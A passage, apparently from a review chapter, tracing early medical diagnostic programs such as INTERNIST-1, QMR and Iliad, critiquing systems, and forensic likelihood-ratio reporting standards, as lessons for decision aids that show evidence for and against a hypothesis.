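The absence of fever takes 15 points off the hypothesis's score, while its presence would have added only 1. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, but so do people with many other illnesses. The unexplained spleen finding alone lowers the score from +10 to −30. A disease that explained the spleen finding but not the loss of appetite would lose only 2 points.

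In INTERNIST-1, a disease's total score mattered only relative to the scores of its competitors. Two diseases counted as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone; otherwise the patient might have both. When the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program announced the diagnosis. The designers chose 90 because a finding that proves a disease outright scores 80. With a smaller lead, the program asked more questions, choosing them according to how many competitors remained and how close their scores were. After announcing a diagnosis, it removed the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest. It could not withdraw a diagnosis if contrary evidence turned up later.

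The team tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, choosing only cases whose main diagnoses were in the knowledge base. Of the 43 major diagnoses in these cases, INTERNIST-1 found 25, the hospital's own doctors 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal 35. The program named fewer diseases that the patients did not have: 11, compared with 13 for the doctors and 13 for the experts. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for use with patients.

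INTERNIST-1's most common fault, in six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. It also counted overlapping findings in full, like the program that scored the same fast pulse twice. Patients with a high blood level of one form of bilirubin, a yellow pigment, usually have it in their urine too. INTERNIST-1 awarded points for each finding, which favoured whichever disease most commonly explained both.

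The transcript of one consultation contains something close to lists of evidence for and against a diagnosis. The patient was a woman over 55 with jaundice and many other complaints. Before asking its first question, the program printed two lists of her findings. The "considering" list had 24 findings that its leading diagnosis, a chronic hepatitis, could explain, and the "disregarding" list had 15 that it could not, including a sudden onset of breathlessness and a sharp chest pain that got worse with breathing. The lists did not show points for each finding, and they omitted findings that the disease should have produced but the patient did not have.

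### Weights for and against an ulcer

The statistician David Spiegelhalter and the physician Robin Knill-Jones went back to using counted data in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (1984). They described a system for patients with dyspepsia, or persistent indigestion, which may come from an ulcer or something less serious. The system gave each symptom a weight of evidence and listed the symptoms for the diagnosis on one side and those against it on the other, with their weights.

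The following example of such a balance sheet uses an invented patient from a clinic where a quarter of patients have an ulcer. The figures are in decibans.

| Evidence for an ulcer | | Evidence against an ulcer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain wakes him at night | +4.0 | He is 24 | −3.0 |
| Eating eases the pain | +3.0 | Pain began only recently | −2.0 |
| His father had an ulcer | +2.0 | | |
| **Total for** | **+9.0** | **Total against** | **−5.0** |

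The evidence favours an ulcer by 4.0 decibans. The starting odds of 1 to 3 equal −4.8 decibans, so the final score is −0.8, a probability of about 45%. A doctor who saw only the two columns would probably guess that an ulcer was more likely than not. With the starting score printed beside them, she can see why it isn't. If her own patients have ulcers more often than the clinic's do, she can change only that number.

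Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones also dealt with overlapping symptoms, a problem in all the earlier programs. They used logistic discrimination, a statistical method that fits all the weights together, so that the weight is divided between two symptoms that usually occur in the same patients. The weights can still be listed and added up, but each one depends on which other symptoms the designers included.

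The method needed few questions. In *Taking a calculated risk*, Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues used 14 simple ones to derive an index that gave the chance of an ulcer.

This was the early system closest to evaluative AI. It showed the evidence for and against a diagnosis, with the strength of each item, so a doctor who disagreed could see which item she disagreed with. But it also gave a final probability, which evaluative AI would leave out. Its weights also depended on the mix of other complaints among the clinic's patients, because it compared having an ulcer with not having one.

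### The few hypotheses a doctor starts with

While programmers were building these systems, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka were studying how doctors diagnose patients unaided. Their 1978 book is the main source of the hypothetico-deductive model of diagnosis. They found that doctors typically form four or five hypotheses within the first minutes of seeing a patient.

INTERNIST-1 could score 500 diseases, but at the start of a consultation it scored them on findings that a doctor had collected with four or five diseases in mind. If she never thought of an embolism, she may never have asked about a recent operation. INTERNIST-1 could fill some gaps with its own questions, but only about diseases that already scored well. The Leeds form reduced the problem by requiring the same information about every patient.

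The finding also suggests that a doctor would want to ask a computer what distinguishes the diagnoses she is considering, since she usually has some in mind by the time she turns to it. None of these programs took her diagnoses as input. In the INTERNIST-1 transcript, the lists of explained and unexplained findings concern the program's own leading diagnosis. A doctor who favoured the disease ranked fourth could not ask for the evidence against it.

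## Diagnostic systems that comment on the doctor's own hypothesis, 1983 onwards

In the 1980s several groups built critiquing systems, programs that commented on the doctor's stated diagnosis or treatment plan. Some of these groups switched to this approach because few doctors were using their earlier programs.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

A full consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes, according to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects* (Miller, 2010). The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in, and watch the program slowly work towards a conclusion. She also needed an account on a computer at Stanford, and could get one only with a research grant.

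Miller and Fred Masarie, a physician who had joined the project as a volunteer, came to blame the design as well as the equipment. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that so few doctors had adopted the diagnostic programs of the 1970s partly because the developers had chosen an ambitious model of diagnostic support. In that model, the doctor gives the computer the facts of a case and receives an answer, as if consulting an oracle. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, Miller and Masarie wanted to replace it with something more interactive that the user controlled.

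Miller adds a practical reason in his history. Few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. They are more likely to get stuck at one step, perhaps because they can't think of a disease that explains two findings together, or don't know which test would separate two candidates. In a 2002 lecture, *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller called the replacement a "catalyst" model, in which the program is a set of tools for particular steps and the doctor is its "pilot". He also concluded that researchers should compare the doctor using the program with the doctor alone and the program alone.

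The complaint about time is now much weaker, because a program that reads an electronic record can produce an answer in seconds. The complaint about wasting the doctor's knowledge still applies, because she has seen the patient and heard him describe the pain, while the program has only what someone recorded. But a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has little reason to open a toolkit.

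### Critiques of a treatment plan

The first critiquing systems dealt with treatment. Perry Miller, an anaesthetist at Yale, built ATTENDING to comment on anaesthetic plans, and trainee anaesthetists used it experimentally. Miller objected in *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) that a program which simulates a physician's decisions in effect tells physicians how to practise. He expected critiquing to have social, medical and legal advantages over that approach.

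His method centred on the risks of each choice and the trade-offs between them. For example, a patient with asthma may need an emergency operation soon after a meal. Putting in a breathing tube quickly protects his lungs from his stomach contents, but doing so under light anaesthesia may set off an asthma attack. Deepening the anaesthetic first lowers that risk but leaves his lungs unprotected for longer. If the anaesthetist has chosen the quick method, a useful critique covers the danger to the patient's airways, the slower method and its own danger, and the drugs that would reduce either danger. Several plans may be acceptable, so the program can discuss the anaesthetist's plan without claiming that another is correct.

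ONCOCIN, a Stanford program for cancer chemotherapy, worked from protocols that specified the drugs and doses. It originally recommended a treatment, which the doctor could change. Doctors complained about having to override its recommendations, often over a small difference in dose. In *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (1983), Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe therefore had the doctor enter her plan first.

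The program works out its own plan from the protocol and the patient's results, then compares it with the doctor's. It explains each difference large enough to matter clinically by tracing it to the rule or result that produced it. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 100 mg and the protocol reduces it to 75 mg when a patient's white cell count is low. The program makes no comment if the doctor enters 75 mg or 74 mg, but if she enters 100 mg, it comments that the low count calls for a reduction. If she has a newer, normal count that nobody has entered, she knows why the program's dose differs from hers and can ignore the comment.

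Commenting on doctors' own hypotheses interrupts them less than giving a recommendation does, and lets them form their own view first. But it still reveals the program's answer, because a doctor who gets no comment can infer that the program agrees, and may become more confident. If she and the program make the same mistake, she gets no warning. Evaluative AI would show her the evidence against her choice even when the model favours it.

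### Asking about one disease

Randolph Miller and his colleagues built Quick Medical Reference (QMR) on INTERNIST-1's disease profiles. By Miller's account, a doctor could now get an answer in seconds or a few minutes. She could look up the findings that best confirm a suspected case of lupus, for example, or the diseases that most resemble gout. She could also name a diagnosis and have QMR critique it against the patient's findings.

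The critique consisted of three ranked lists. The lists below are for a doctor who suspects alcoholic hepatitis in the invented patient from the INTERNIST-1 example, who has been drinking, has no fever and has a massively enlarged spleen. The ratings come from the project's profile of that disease.

| List | Findings |
|---|---|
| Present and explained by the diagnosis | Recent drinking; tender upper right abdomen; jaundice; loss of appetite |
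| Expected with the diagnosis but absent | Fever, which occurs in the substantial majority of cases |
| Not yet checked and worth checking | A type of white blood cell around the liver's small vessels on biopsy, which occurs in essentially all cases |

The first two lists resemble the "for" and "against" columns in the table for the breathless man. The third covers what the doctor should do next, which neither column does. The biopsy could settle the matter either way, because alcoholic hepatitis is the most common cause of that finding, and a biopsy without the finding would count heavily against the disease.

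The enlarged spleen does not fit any of the three lists as Miller describes them, because it is present but alcoholic hepatitis does not explain it. INTERNIST-1 subtracted 40 points from the disease's score for this finding, more than all the other findings together had added, so a doctor reading only these lists would miss the strongest reason to doubt her diagnosis. Miller also describes the third list as steps towards confirming the diagnosis, which is a poor guide for a doctor who has fixed on the wrong one. Van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, mentions other QMR functions for ruling a diagnosis in or out and for comparing diagnoses.

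Iliad, from the University of Utah, began as a teaching program for medical students. For each disease, it stored how often a finding occurs in patients with the disease and how often it occurs in other patients of the same clinic or hospital (Warner 1992, *The Iliad Program*). The ratio of these two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, and Iliad took the prior odds from how common each disease was locally.

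In Warner's demonstration of the diagnostic program Iliad, a woman of 33 has been short of breath for years. Iliad ranks heart failure first, with a probability of 22%, and emphysema second, with 15%. Its list also includes alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited shortage of a protein that protects the lungs, and her doctor asks how to pursue it. Iliad suggests asking about earlier lung disease. The woman has been told she may have emphysema, and the doctor then finds faint breath sounds, limited movement of the diaphragm and unusually slow exhalation. Iliad now gives the deficiency a probability above 95% and suggests a $40 blood test.

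There is reason to doubt that probability. If one in 200 such patients has the deficiency, reaching 95% takes about 36 decibans of evidence. Emphysema of any cause produces all three physical signs, so once the doctor knows the patient has emphysema, the signs add little evidence about its cause. Iliad's designers could bundle overlapping findings into one item, so that blue skin and low blood oxygen, for example, both counted as "hypoxemia", but experts had to define each bundle by hand.

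Warner's group later added a critiquing mode, because doctors often had a good idea of the diagnosis early on. The doctor enters her hypothesis, and Iliad prompts her for the findings needed to confirm it or rule it out. Her answers either support her diagnosis or lead the program to suggest more likely ones. This helps a doctor who never thought of the right disease, but it brings back the program's ranking. DXplain, which G. Octo Barnett and colleagues developed in Boston from 1986, also listed diseases and could justify each one.

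### What the tests found

Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested DXplain, Iliad, QMR and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered each case in the program's own vocabulary and compared the program's list of diagnoses with the experts' list. Across the four programs, the proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and the average proportion of diagnoses that were relevant ranged from 19% to 37%. At those rates, 13 to 16 diseases in a list of 20 would be irrelevant.

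On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered and accepted as relevant. Even specialists could benefit from the lists if they could pick out the useful entries, and Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians with that ability. No doctor in the study made a diagnosis with a program's help, so it was not the test that Randolph Miller had asked for.

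Charles Friedman, Arthur Elstein and colleagues ran such a test in *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999). They recruited equal numbers of senior doctors, residents and final-year students, 216 people in all, at three academic medical centres. Each worked through 9 of 36 hard cases, first alone and then with QMR or Iliad, and listed possible diagnoses both times. The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards.

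The gain was about six cases in a hundred, and students gained more than doctors did. This does not fit well with Berner and colleagues' advice, which favours experienced users, although students also had more room to improve. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the case again, since nobody did so without a computer. The result also does not show how much of the gain came from the ranked list and how much from asking about a single disease.

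Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested critiquing more directly in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). Their subjects were medical technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood, which hospitals must do before some transfusions. A technologist tests the blood against red cells with known markers and eliminates the antibodies that do not fit the reactions. In the study, technologists marked their eliminations on a screen, and the program commented when a step looked wrong. Technologists who received critiques made fewer wrong identifications than those who did not.

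The technologist's task was unusually well suited to critiquing because it has a limited set of answers and well-established rules, and the program could follow her reasoning from marks she was making anyway. It would be harder to follow the reasoning of a doctor investigating breathlessness, who does most of it in her head.

Later trials tested when doctors should receive suggestions during a consultation. In *Early Diagnostic Suggestions Improve Accuracy of GPs* (2015), Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues gave 297 British general practitioners nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking the patient anything, another received suggestions after gathering information, and a control group received none. The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 31%, which would take a doctor who is right 60% of the time to about 66%. The late suggestions made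 no reliable difference.

In *Should Electronic Differential Diagnosis Support Be Used Early or Late in the Diagnostic Process?* (2022), Matt Sibbald and colleagues tested Isabel, a web-based program that suggests diagnoses from a description of the case. Students and doctors used it on written cases, either after reading only the main complaint or after reading the whole case. Early use added about two diagnoses to their lists, and late use added about one. The chance that the list included the correct diagnosis rose by 7 percentage points with early use and 8 with late use.

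The difference may arise because Kostopoulou's doctors had to decide what to ask, while Sibbald's participants were given the whole case. An early list could therefore prompt Kostopoulou's doctors to ask a question they would otherwise have missed. If so, an aid that evaluates a doctor's hypothesis after she has finished examining the patient comes too late to correct the most damaging omissions. However, both trials tested lists of possible diagnoses, not evidence for and against them.

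Developers still often compare programs with doctors. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* (2022), for instance, tests a prototype called MidasMed against other online aids and physicians. The prototype lists diseases and suggests further findings to look for, as Iliad did.

### Why doctors seldom used them

Data entry was the most obvious obstacle. Eight physicians in southern Utah tried Iliad in their practices for a few weeks. Warner reported that they found it interesting, but most thought data entry took too long for a busy day. In response, his group simplified the entry screens, added the critiquing mode and wrote a version of the questions that patients could answer themselves. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994), Randolph Miller accepted that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but called the statement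 misleading because many kinds of diagnostic programs had become common. Those that spread most easily did narrow jobs, such as interpreting heart tracings, where the machine already had the data. Miller thought general systems would do best where hospital computers could supply the data.

The toolkit was also hard to learn. Miller's team gave free copies of QMR to doctors at meetings of the American College of Physicians, but a one-hour lecture and demonstration was not enough to teach them to use it. Doctors expected functions that QMR lacked, overlooked ones it had, and needed individual teaching on their own problems. Miller suspected that QMR's sales eventually faltered because buyers had too little of this training. An oracle requires less of its users, who only have to supply the facts and read the answer.

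Long lists of possible diagnoses added to the doctor's work. Miller gives the example of a doctor who enters four findings: fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count. QMR returned 135 possible diagnoses, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. The list is useful to a doctor who spots a neglected diagnosis among the first few entries, but nobody will examine the evidence for and against all 135.

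Van Ginneken pointed out that if a disease is missing from a program's list, the doctor cannot easily tell whether the program rejected it or did not cover it. A doctor who knows the field well enough to be sure that the program covers it may not need help forming a list, while one who doesn't know the field cannot judge how far to trust the list. An aid that evaluates only the doctor's chosen hypotheses has the same problem, since she cannot easily tell whether missing evidence was left out of the program or doesn't exist.

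She also noted that a stand-alone program works only when someone decides to consult it, and that doctors who feel sure of a diagnosis, who are most at risk from fixation, don't. She proposed a "watchdog" that would read the patient's record and interrupt only when the doctor's list omitted a probable disease or conflicted with an observation. There was evidence that short, unrequested comments could change what doctors do. In a 1976 trial by Clement McDonald, cited in Randolph Miller's lecture, nine physicians acted on 51% of events when a computer drew attention to them and on 22% when it did not. However, the prompts concerned the management of known conditions, which is easier to automate than diagnosis.

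Van Ginneken foresaw that doctors might rely on a watchdog too much, or ignore it because too many of its comments were wrong. The second problem is likely wherever serious omissions are rare. Suppose doctors overlook an important disease in 10 of every 1,000 consultations, and the watchdog catches 8 of them. If it also comments needlessly in 5% of the other consultations, it produces about 50 false alarms, and only 8 of its 58 comments point to a disease the doctor missed.

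## Forensic reports that state the strength of evidence and leave the verdict to the court

Even the critiquing systems revealed the program's answer. Forensic scientists have tried harder to keep their own conclusions out of their reports. A scientist who finds glass on a suspect's coat reports how probable that finding would be if the suspect had broken a certain window, and how probable it would be if he had nothing to do with it. The court decides whether he broke the window.

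### The scientist's part and the court's part

Forensic scientists call the competing hypotheses "propositions", and usually take one from the prosecution's account and one from the defence's. In terms of Bayes' rule, the court supplies the prior odds, based on everything else it has heard, such as an alibi or an eyewitness. The scientist supplies the likelihood ratio for her findings, and the court is responsible for the posterior odds and the verdict. Few jurors do the multiplication, but the division of work still makes sense because they don't know how often ordinary clothes carry glass, and the scientist does. She usually hasn't heard the alibi that the jurors have, so she could not judge the man's guilt even if the law allowed it.

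The statistician Dennis Lindley worked out this use of the ratio in 1977, and Ian Evett extended it in the 1980s to traces such as glass and fibres. Colin Aitken and Franco Taroni wrote a standard textbook on it. In 2000 Evett and his colleagues stated three principles, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes adapted for the guideline it gives its member laboratories, ENFSI (2015):

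1. The scientist interprets findings within the circumstances of the case.
2. An interpretation is meaningful only if it addresses at least two competing propositions.
3. The scientist considers the probability of the findings given each proposition, and not the probability of the propositions.

The circumstances can reverse the meaning of a finding. Suppose a victim's clothes carry two rare fibres that match a suspect's jacket. If the jacket sheds heavily and the alleged struggle would have left dozens of fibres, finding only two may count in the suspect's favour, even though a report of the match alone would sound incriminating.

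If the defence offers no account, the scientist may adopt the alternative it would most reasonably argue and state that a different one could change her assessment. Otherwise she can list possible explanations or describe what she found, but ENFSI does not count either as an evaluation. ENFSI also excludes categorical conclusions, such as a fingerprint examiner's statement that a mark came from a particular person. Such a statement goes beyond the findings, much as a program does when it names a disease.

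### Glass on a coat

One of ENFSI's worked examples comes from a real burglary case, with the details altered. An alarm went off at a house, and police found a man standing by a gate there. Someone had smashed a window with a tool and climbed through. The man said he was looking for a dog and denied having been near the window. Police took his coat within the hour.

The scientist first wrote down what she expected to find. A coat of that material holds glass well, so she thought that a man who had broken the window would have more than three fragments of its glass on him in eight cases out of ten. ENFSI asks for this step so that scientists do not adjust their expectations to fit the results. The step also lets scientists treat a lack of glass as evidence. If she had found none, the ratio would have been at most 0.2, meaning that a coat with no glass on it was at least five times as probable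 if the man was uninvolved as if he had broken the window.

In fact she recovered more than twenty fragments and examined eight. Six matched the window in the way they bent light, and the two of these that she analysed chemically matched it in composition too. The other two fragments came from some other glass. She combined three comparisons:

| Finding | If he broke the window | If he had nothing to do with it | Ratio |
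|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of glass on the coat | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| The matching group is large | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
| The group matches this window | 1 | 0.009 | 111 |
| **Combined** | **0.208** | **0.000108** | **about 1,900** |

If the suspect broke the window, one group of glass fragments came from it and the other was stray. A survey of clothing had found exactly one stray group on 26% of people. If he did not break it, both groups were stray. Only 12% of people carried two stray groups, and the scientist doubled that figure because either group could have been the one that happened to match the window. About 5% of stray groups were large. She estimated the chance of a match at 0.009 from a laboratory collection of glass in which 19 of 2,326 samples would have matched. She reported a likelihood ratio "in the order of 2000".

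The 0.8 rested on her experience, and the result is sensitive to it. If a man who broke the window would carry that much glass in only four cases out of ten, the ratio would be about 960. ENFSI recommends that scientists test different figures this way. It accepts personal estimates where there are no data, as long as the scientist expresses them as numbers and can explain where they came from.

### DNA that nobody disputes

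The choice of propositions matters as much as the figures. In another of ENFSI's examples, police chased a car, saw someone throw a bag of heroin from it and arrested the three occupants. An officer then went back, put on new gloves and picked up the bag. The main DNA profile on it matched one of the men, Mr J. The men said that if their DNA was on the bag, the officer had carried it there after arresting them.

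The dispute was over how Mr J's DNA got onto the bag, so the scientist compared the proposition that Mr J had handled the bag with the proposition that a stranger had handled it and the officer had transferred Mr J's DNA. A report that only one person in many millions shares Mr J's profile would have sounded overwhelming, but that figure bears on whose DNA it was, not on how it got there.

If Mr J had handled the bag, she put the probability of finding his DNA at 0.3, because experiments had recovered usable profiles from about 30% of handled objects. On the other account, four things had to happen. Mr J's DNA had to reach the officer's hand (0.5), pass to the outside of a glove (0.2), and pass from the glove to the bag (0.01), and the person who really handled the bag had to leave no usable DNA (0.7). The product is 0.0007, and 0.3 divided by 0.0007 is about 430, which she reported as "in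 the order of 400".

The 0.01 is the weakest figure, because few researchers had studied DNA after three transfers and one study had detected none. If the true figure were 0.1, the ratio would be 43. The calculation at least lets a defence expert see which number to challenge.

### From the ratio to a phrase

Many laboratories express the likelihood ratio in words. The table uses an example scale from ENFSI. Its last column, added here, gives the highest probability that evidence in each class could produce from starting odds of 1 to 1,000.

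| Likelihood ratio | Support for the stated proposition over the alternative | Highest probability from odds of 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak | 1% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | 9% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | 50% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | 91% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | 99.9% |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Above 99.9% |

The forensic terms are more cautious than those statisticians use. A ratio of 50 is "moderate" on the forensic scale, while Jeffreys called it "very strong". Even specialists misapply such phrases. ENFSI's scale reserves "far more probable" for ratios above 10,000, but the glass report used it for a ratio of 2,000. The report also gave the number, so a careful reader could see what the phrase meant.

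### The prosecutor's fallacy

A lawyer who told the jury that a ratio of 2,000 means the odds are 2,000 to 1 that the man broke the window would commit the prosecutor's fallacy. This fallacy confuses the probability of the findings given a proposition with the probability of the proposition given the findings.

If the court has heard that police found the man by the gate, and thinks he is as likely as not to have broken the window, the glass raises the odds of his guilt from even to 2,000 to 1. The lawyer's figure of 99.95% is then right. But suppose the police had no such lead, checked the coats of 10,000 people, one of whom had broken the window, and found the same glass on his. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. He is probably innocent, but the lawyer would still put the probability of guilt at 99.95%.

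The fallacy takes only a small change in wording, from the correct "the glass is 2,000 times more probable if he broke the window" to "it is 2,000 times more probable that he broke the window." Even the correct version compares only two accounts, and both could be false. The man might have picked up the glass by standing nearby while someone else broke the window.

### R v T and the shoeprints

In R v T (2010) the Court of Appeal in London objected to the use of likelihood ratios for shoeprints. A jury had convicted T of murder, partly because marks at the scene resembled the soles of his Nike trainers. The prosecution's expert had reported "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the proposition that T's shoes made the marks. The calculation behind those words appeared in neither his report nor his evidence at trial, but Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011) set it out in *Forensic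 Science Evidence in Question*.

He assumed the pattern would certainly match if T's shoes had made the marks. In his laboratory's database, 20% of shoes had that pattern, so the likelihood ratio for the pattern was 5. He judged that half of such shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. With size and damage included, the combined ratio was roughly 100.

Under cross-examination he gave other figures. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole over ten years, only 3% of them in T's size, while people in the United Kingdom had bought some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. Taken at face value, these figures would put the frequency of the pattern alone at about one in 380 instead of one in five. The jury therefore heard figures that made T's shoes seem much rarer than the expert had assumed. The court allowed the appeal, and Redmayne and colleagues agreed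 that the switch in figures was a good reason to do so.

The court went further and held that footwear experts should not use likelihood ratios or other formulas, because there was too little data. The laboratory's database held 8,122 shoes, while people bought about 42 million pairs a year. The court accepted ratios for DNA and possibly for other fields with firm statistics. For footwear, it preferred experts to say that a shoe "could have made" the mark, which it thought more precise than "moderate support".

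Redmayne and colleagues answered that "could have made" is true of any other shoe that fits the mark, yet jurors will assume that the prosecution would not mention it unless it mattered. They cited the case of Barry George, whose murder conviction rested partly on a particle of gunshot residue in his pocket. On appeal it emerged that the particle could have come from the gun but was equally probable whether or not he had fired it, which means its likelihood ratio was 1.

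They also thought the court had judged the database by the wrong standard. Pollsters draw sound conclusions from about 1,000 voters, and a laboratory's collection of suspects' shoes may be a better guide than national sales to the shoes that burglars and killers wear. In their view, the court should have asked whether the data could justify a conclusion as mild as "moderate support". Berger, Buckleton and colleagues feared in *Evidence evaluation* (2011) that people would read the judgment as opposing the logical interpretation of evidence in general.

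The court's complaint about secrecy is the strongest part of the judgment. An expert who does a calculation and reports only an adjective gives the other side nothing to check. But banning the calculation makes that problem worse, because the expert must still choose an adjective on some other basis. In T's case, the ratios had allowed a second expert to check the work.

Later decisions were more permissive, though not always more logical. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) discusses R v South (2011), in which the same court allowed an expert to use the verbal equivalent of a ratio as long as he did not call it "scientific". He could even state how probable it was that a shoe made a mark, provided he relied on personal experience rather than systematically collected data. In a 2013 judgment on DNA evidence, published by The National Archives, the court rejected the argument that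 an expert needs statistics to give an evaluative opinion.

### Whose ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), two statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raised a deeper objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They argued that Bayes' rule describes how one person should revise her own opinion, using her own prior odds and her own likelihood ratio. The theory does not justify a juror multiplying her own odds by an expert's ratio.

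They gave several reasons why the two ratios could differ. One is that people may have different alternatives in mind. "He had nothing to do with it" covers both a clerk who never goes near broken glass and a glazier who works with it all day. If a juror thinks the man is a glazier, she might expect half of the stray groups on his coat to be large, instead of one in twenty. The ratio in the burglary case would then be about 190 instead of 1,900. The same difficulty arises when "not A" is a mixture of B and C.

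Another reason is the choice of statistical model. Lund and Iyer took measurements of ten fragments from a window and five from a suspect, and calculated the ratio under many models that all fit the available data. The answer varied substantially with the model. They also used software to score the similarity of fingerprints from 10,000 simulated fingers. None of the 100,000 comparisons between different fingers scored above 36, so calculating a ratio for a score of 38 requires an assumption about how quickly such scores become rarer beyond the data. Lund and Iyer proposed that experts show the range of ratios under progressively stricter assumptions, which they called an uncertainty pyramid. They still saw the likelihood ratio as one possible way for experts to communicate.

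Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) replied in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* that nobody had recommended the substitution. In their account, the expert explains her ratio and answers questions about it, and the jury then accepts, rejects or adapts it. They added that a ratio has no "true value", since it describes someone's state of knowledge. They agreed that varying the assumptions is good practice, but said that courts already explore them, sometimes in depth. They noted that a party in an Australian case had used Lund and Iyer's argument eleven days after it appeared, and worried that experts who gave up ratios might go back to categorical conclusions, which leave the assumptions completely hidden.

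Despite their tone, the two sides agree that a juror may depart from the expert's figure and needs to know how the expert reached it. They disagree about whether the expert must volunteer the range of reasonable answers or can leave it to come out under questioning. Gittelson and colleagues' defence depends on good questioning. If no one asks about glaziers, the jury hears one number and can't tell that it could be ten times too high.

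### How people read the statements

Stating the strength of evidence helps only if jurors understand the statement. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and people recruited online. According to slides from NSW Public Defenders, an Australian legal service, participants stated how much more likely the defendant was to be guilty than not guilty, or the reverse, first on the facts of the case and again after the expert evidence. Some saw the expert's ratio as a number and others saw the matching phrase. The ratios were 4.5 ("weak or limited" support), 450 ("moderately strong") and 495,000 ("very strong").

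A likelihood ratio of 4.5 should make a defendant seem somewhat more likely to be guilty, and people who saw the number responded that way, according to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*. People who read "weak or limited" support thought he was less likely to be guilty than before, which Martire and colleagues call the weak evidence effect. On the slides, the phrase multiplied the odds of guilt by 0.75 instead of 4.5.

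One explanation is that listeners wonder whether this is the best the prosecution can do. That is a fairly sensible question in a trial, since a prosecutor with stronger evidence would normally produce it. In a note to its scale, ENFSI tells scientists to add an explanation wherever a reader might misread "weak support" as support for the other side.

The stronger phrases had too little effect. They multiplied the odds of guilt by only about 1.2 to 1.3, although they stood for likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000. Some discount is reasonable because laboratories make mistakes. If a laboratory wrongly declares a match once in 500 cases, no match it declares can justify a ratio above 500, however rare the characteristic. But that error rate would not reduce 450 to 1.3. Participants may not have trusted the expert, or may not have known how strong "moderately strong" was meant to be.

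Information about how well examiners perform and how often they make errors may work better than likelihood ratios. *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* compares the two. In its first experiment, with 738 participants, people distinguished strong evidence from weak more sharply when they had the performance information. That result supports telling people how often a method is wrong, which a ratio alone does not show. Mock jurors don't hear lawyers' questions or reach a real verdict, so the size of these effects in court is uncertain.

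### Standards since 2015

The approach has moved from individual laboratories into national and international rules. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute had used the approach in every department since 2010. ENFSI (2016) followed its guideline with a primer for lawyers, who have to question the experts.

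In June 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025), on interpretation. It applies to every forensic discipline and covers opinions based on human judgement as well as those based on a statistical model, two kinds the Court of Appeal had sharply distinguished in R v T. The standard does not count naming a chemical as interpretation when the test is selective and sensitive enough to identify it directly. A companion standard, ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 5* (2025), requires reports to be clear, complete, transparent and impartial. *Finally a really forensic worldwide standard* (Berger, 2025) welcomed the series as an internationally agreed framework after many reports had called for a better scientific foundation.

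Britain's Forensic Science Regulator has issued guidance on interpretation to support the second version of its code of practice. The guidance builds on the regulator's earlier work on evaluative opinions and describes four broad categories of interpretation. It applies to practitioners whether or not they regard themselves as expert witnesses. Such standards can make laboratories more consistent, but jurors may still misunderstand the results.

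### What a decision aid can borrow

Several forensic rules would improve the doctor's table of findings for and against an embolism. The table could name the alternative hypothesis beside each entry, as a forensic report does. It could include findings that the disease should have produced but did not, which a forensic scientist can spot because she writes down her expectations in advance. It could also show which figures come from counts of patients and which are estimates.

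The experiments suggest printing numbers beside the words. A doctor who reads "weak support" for an embolism might take it as a reason to stop looking, as Martire and colleagues' participants did. That inference would be less justified for her than for a juror. A prosecutor chooses which evidence to present, so a weak item may mean that nothing better exists. An aid that lists every finding in the record makes no such selection, so a weak item doesn't suggest that stronger evidence is missing.

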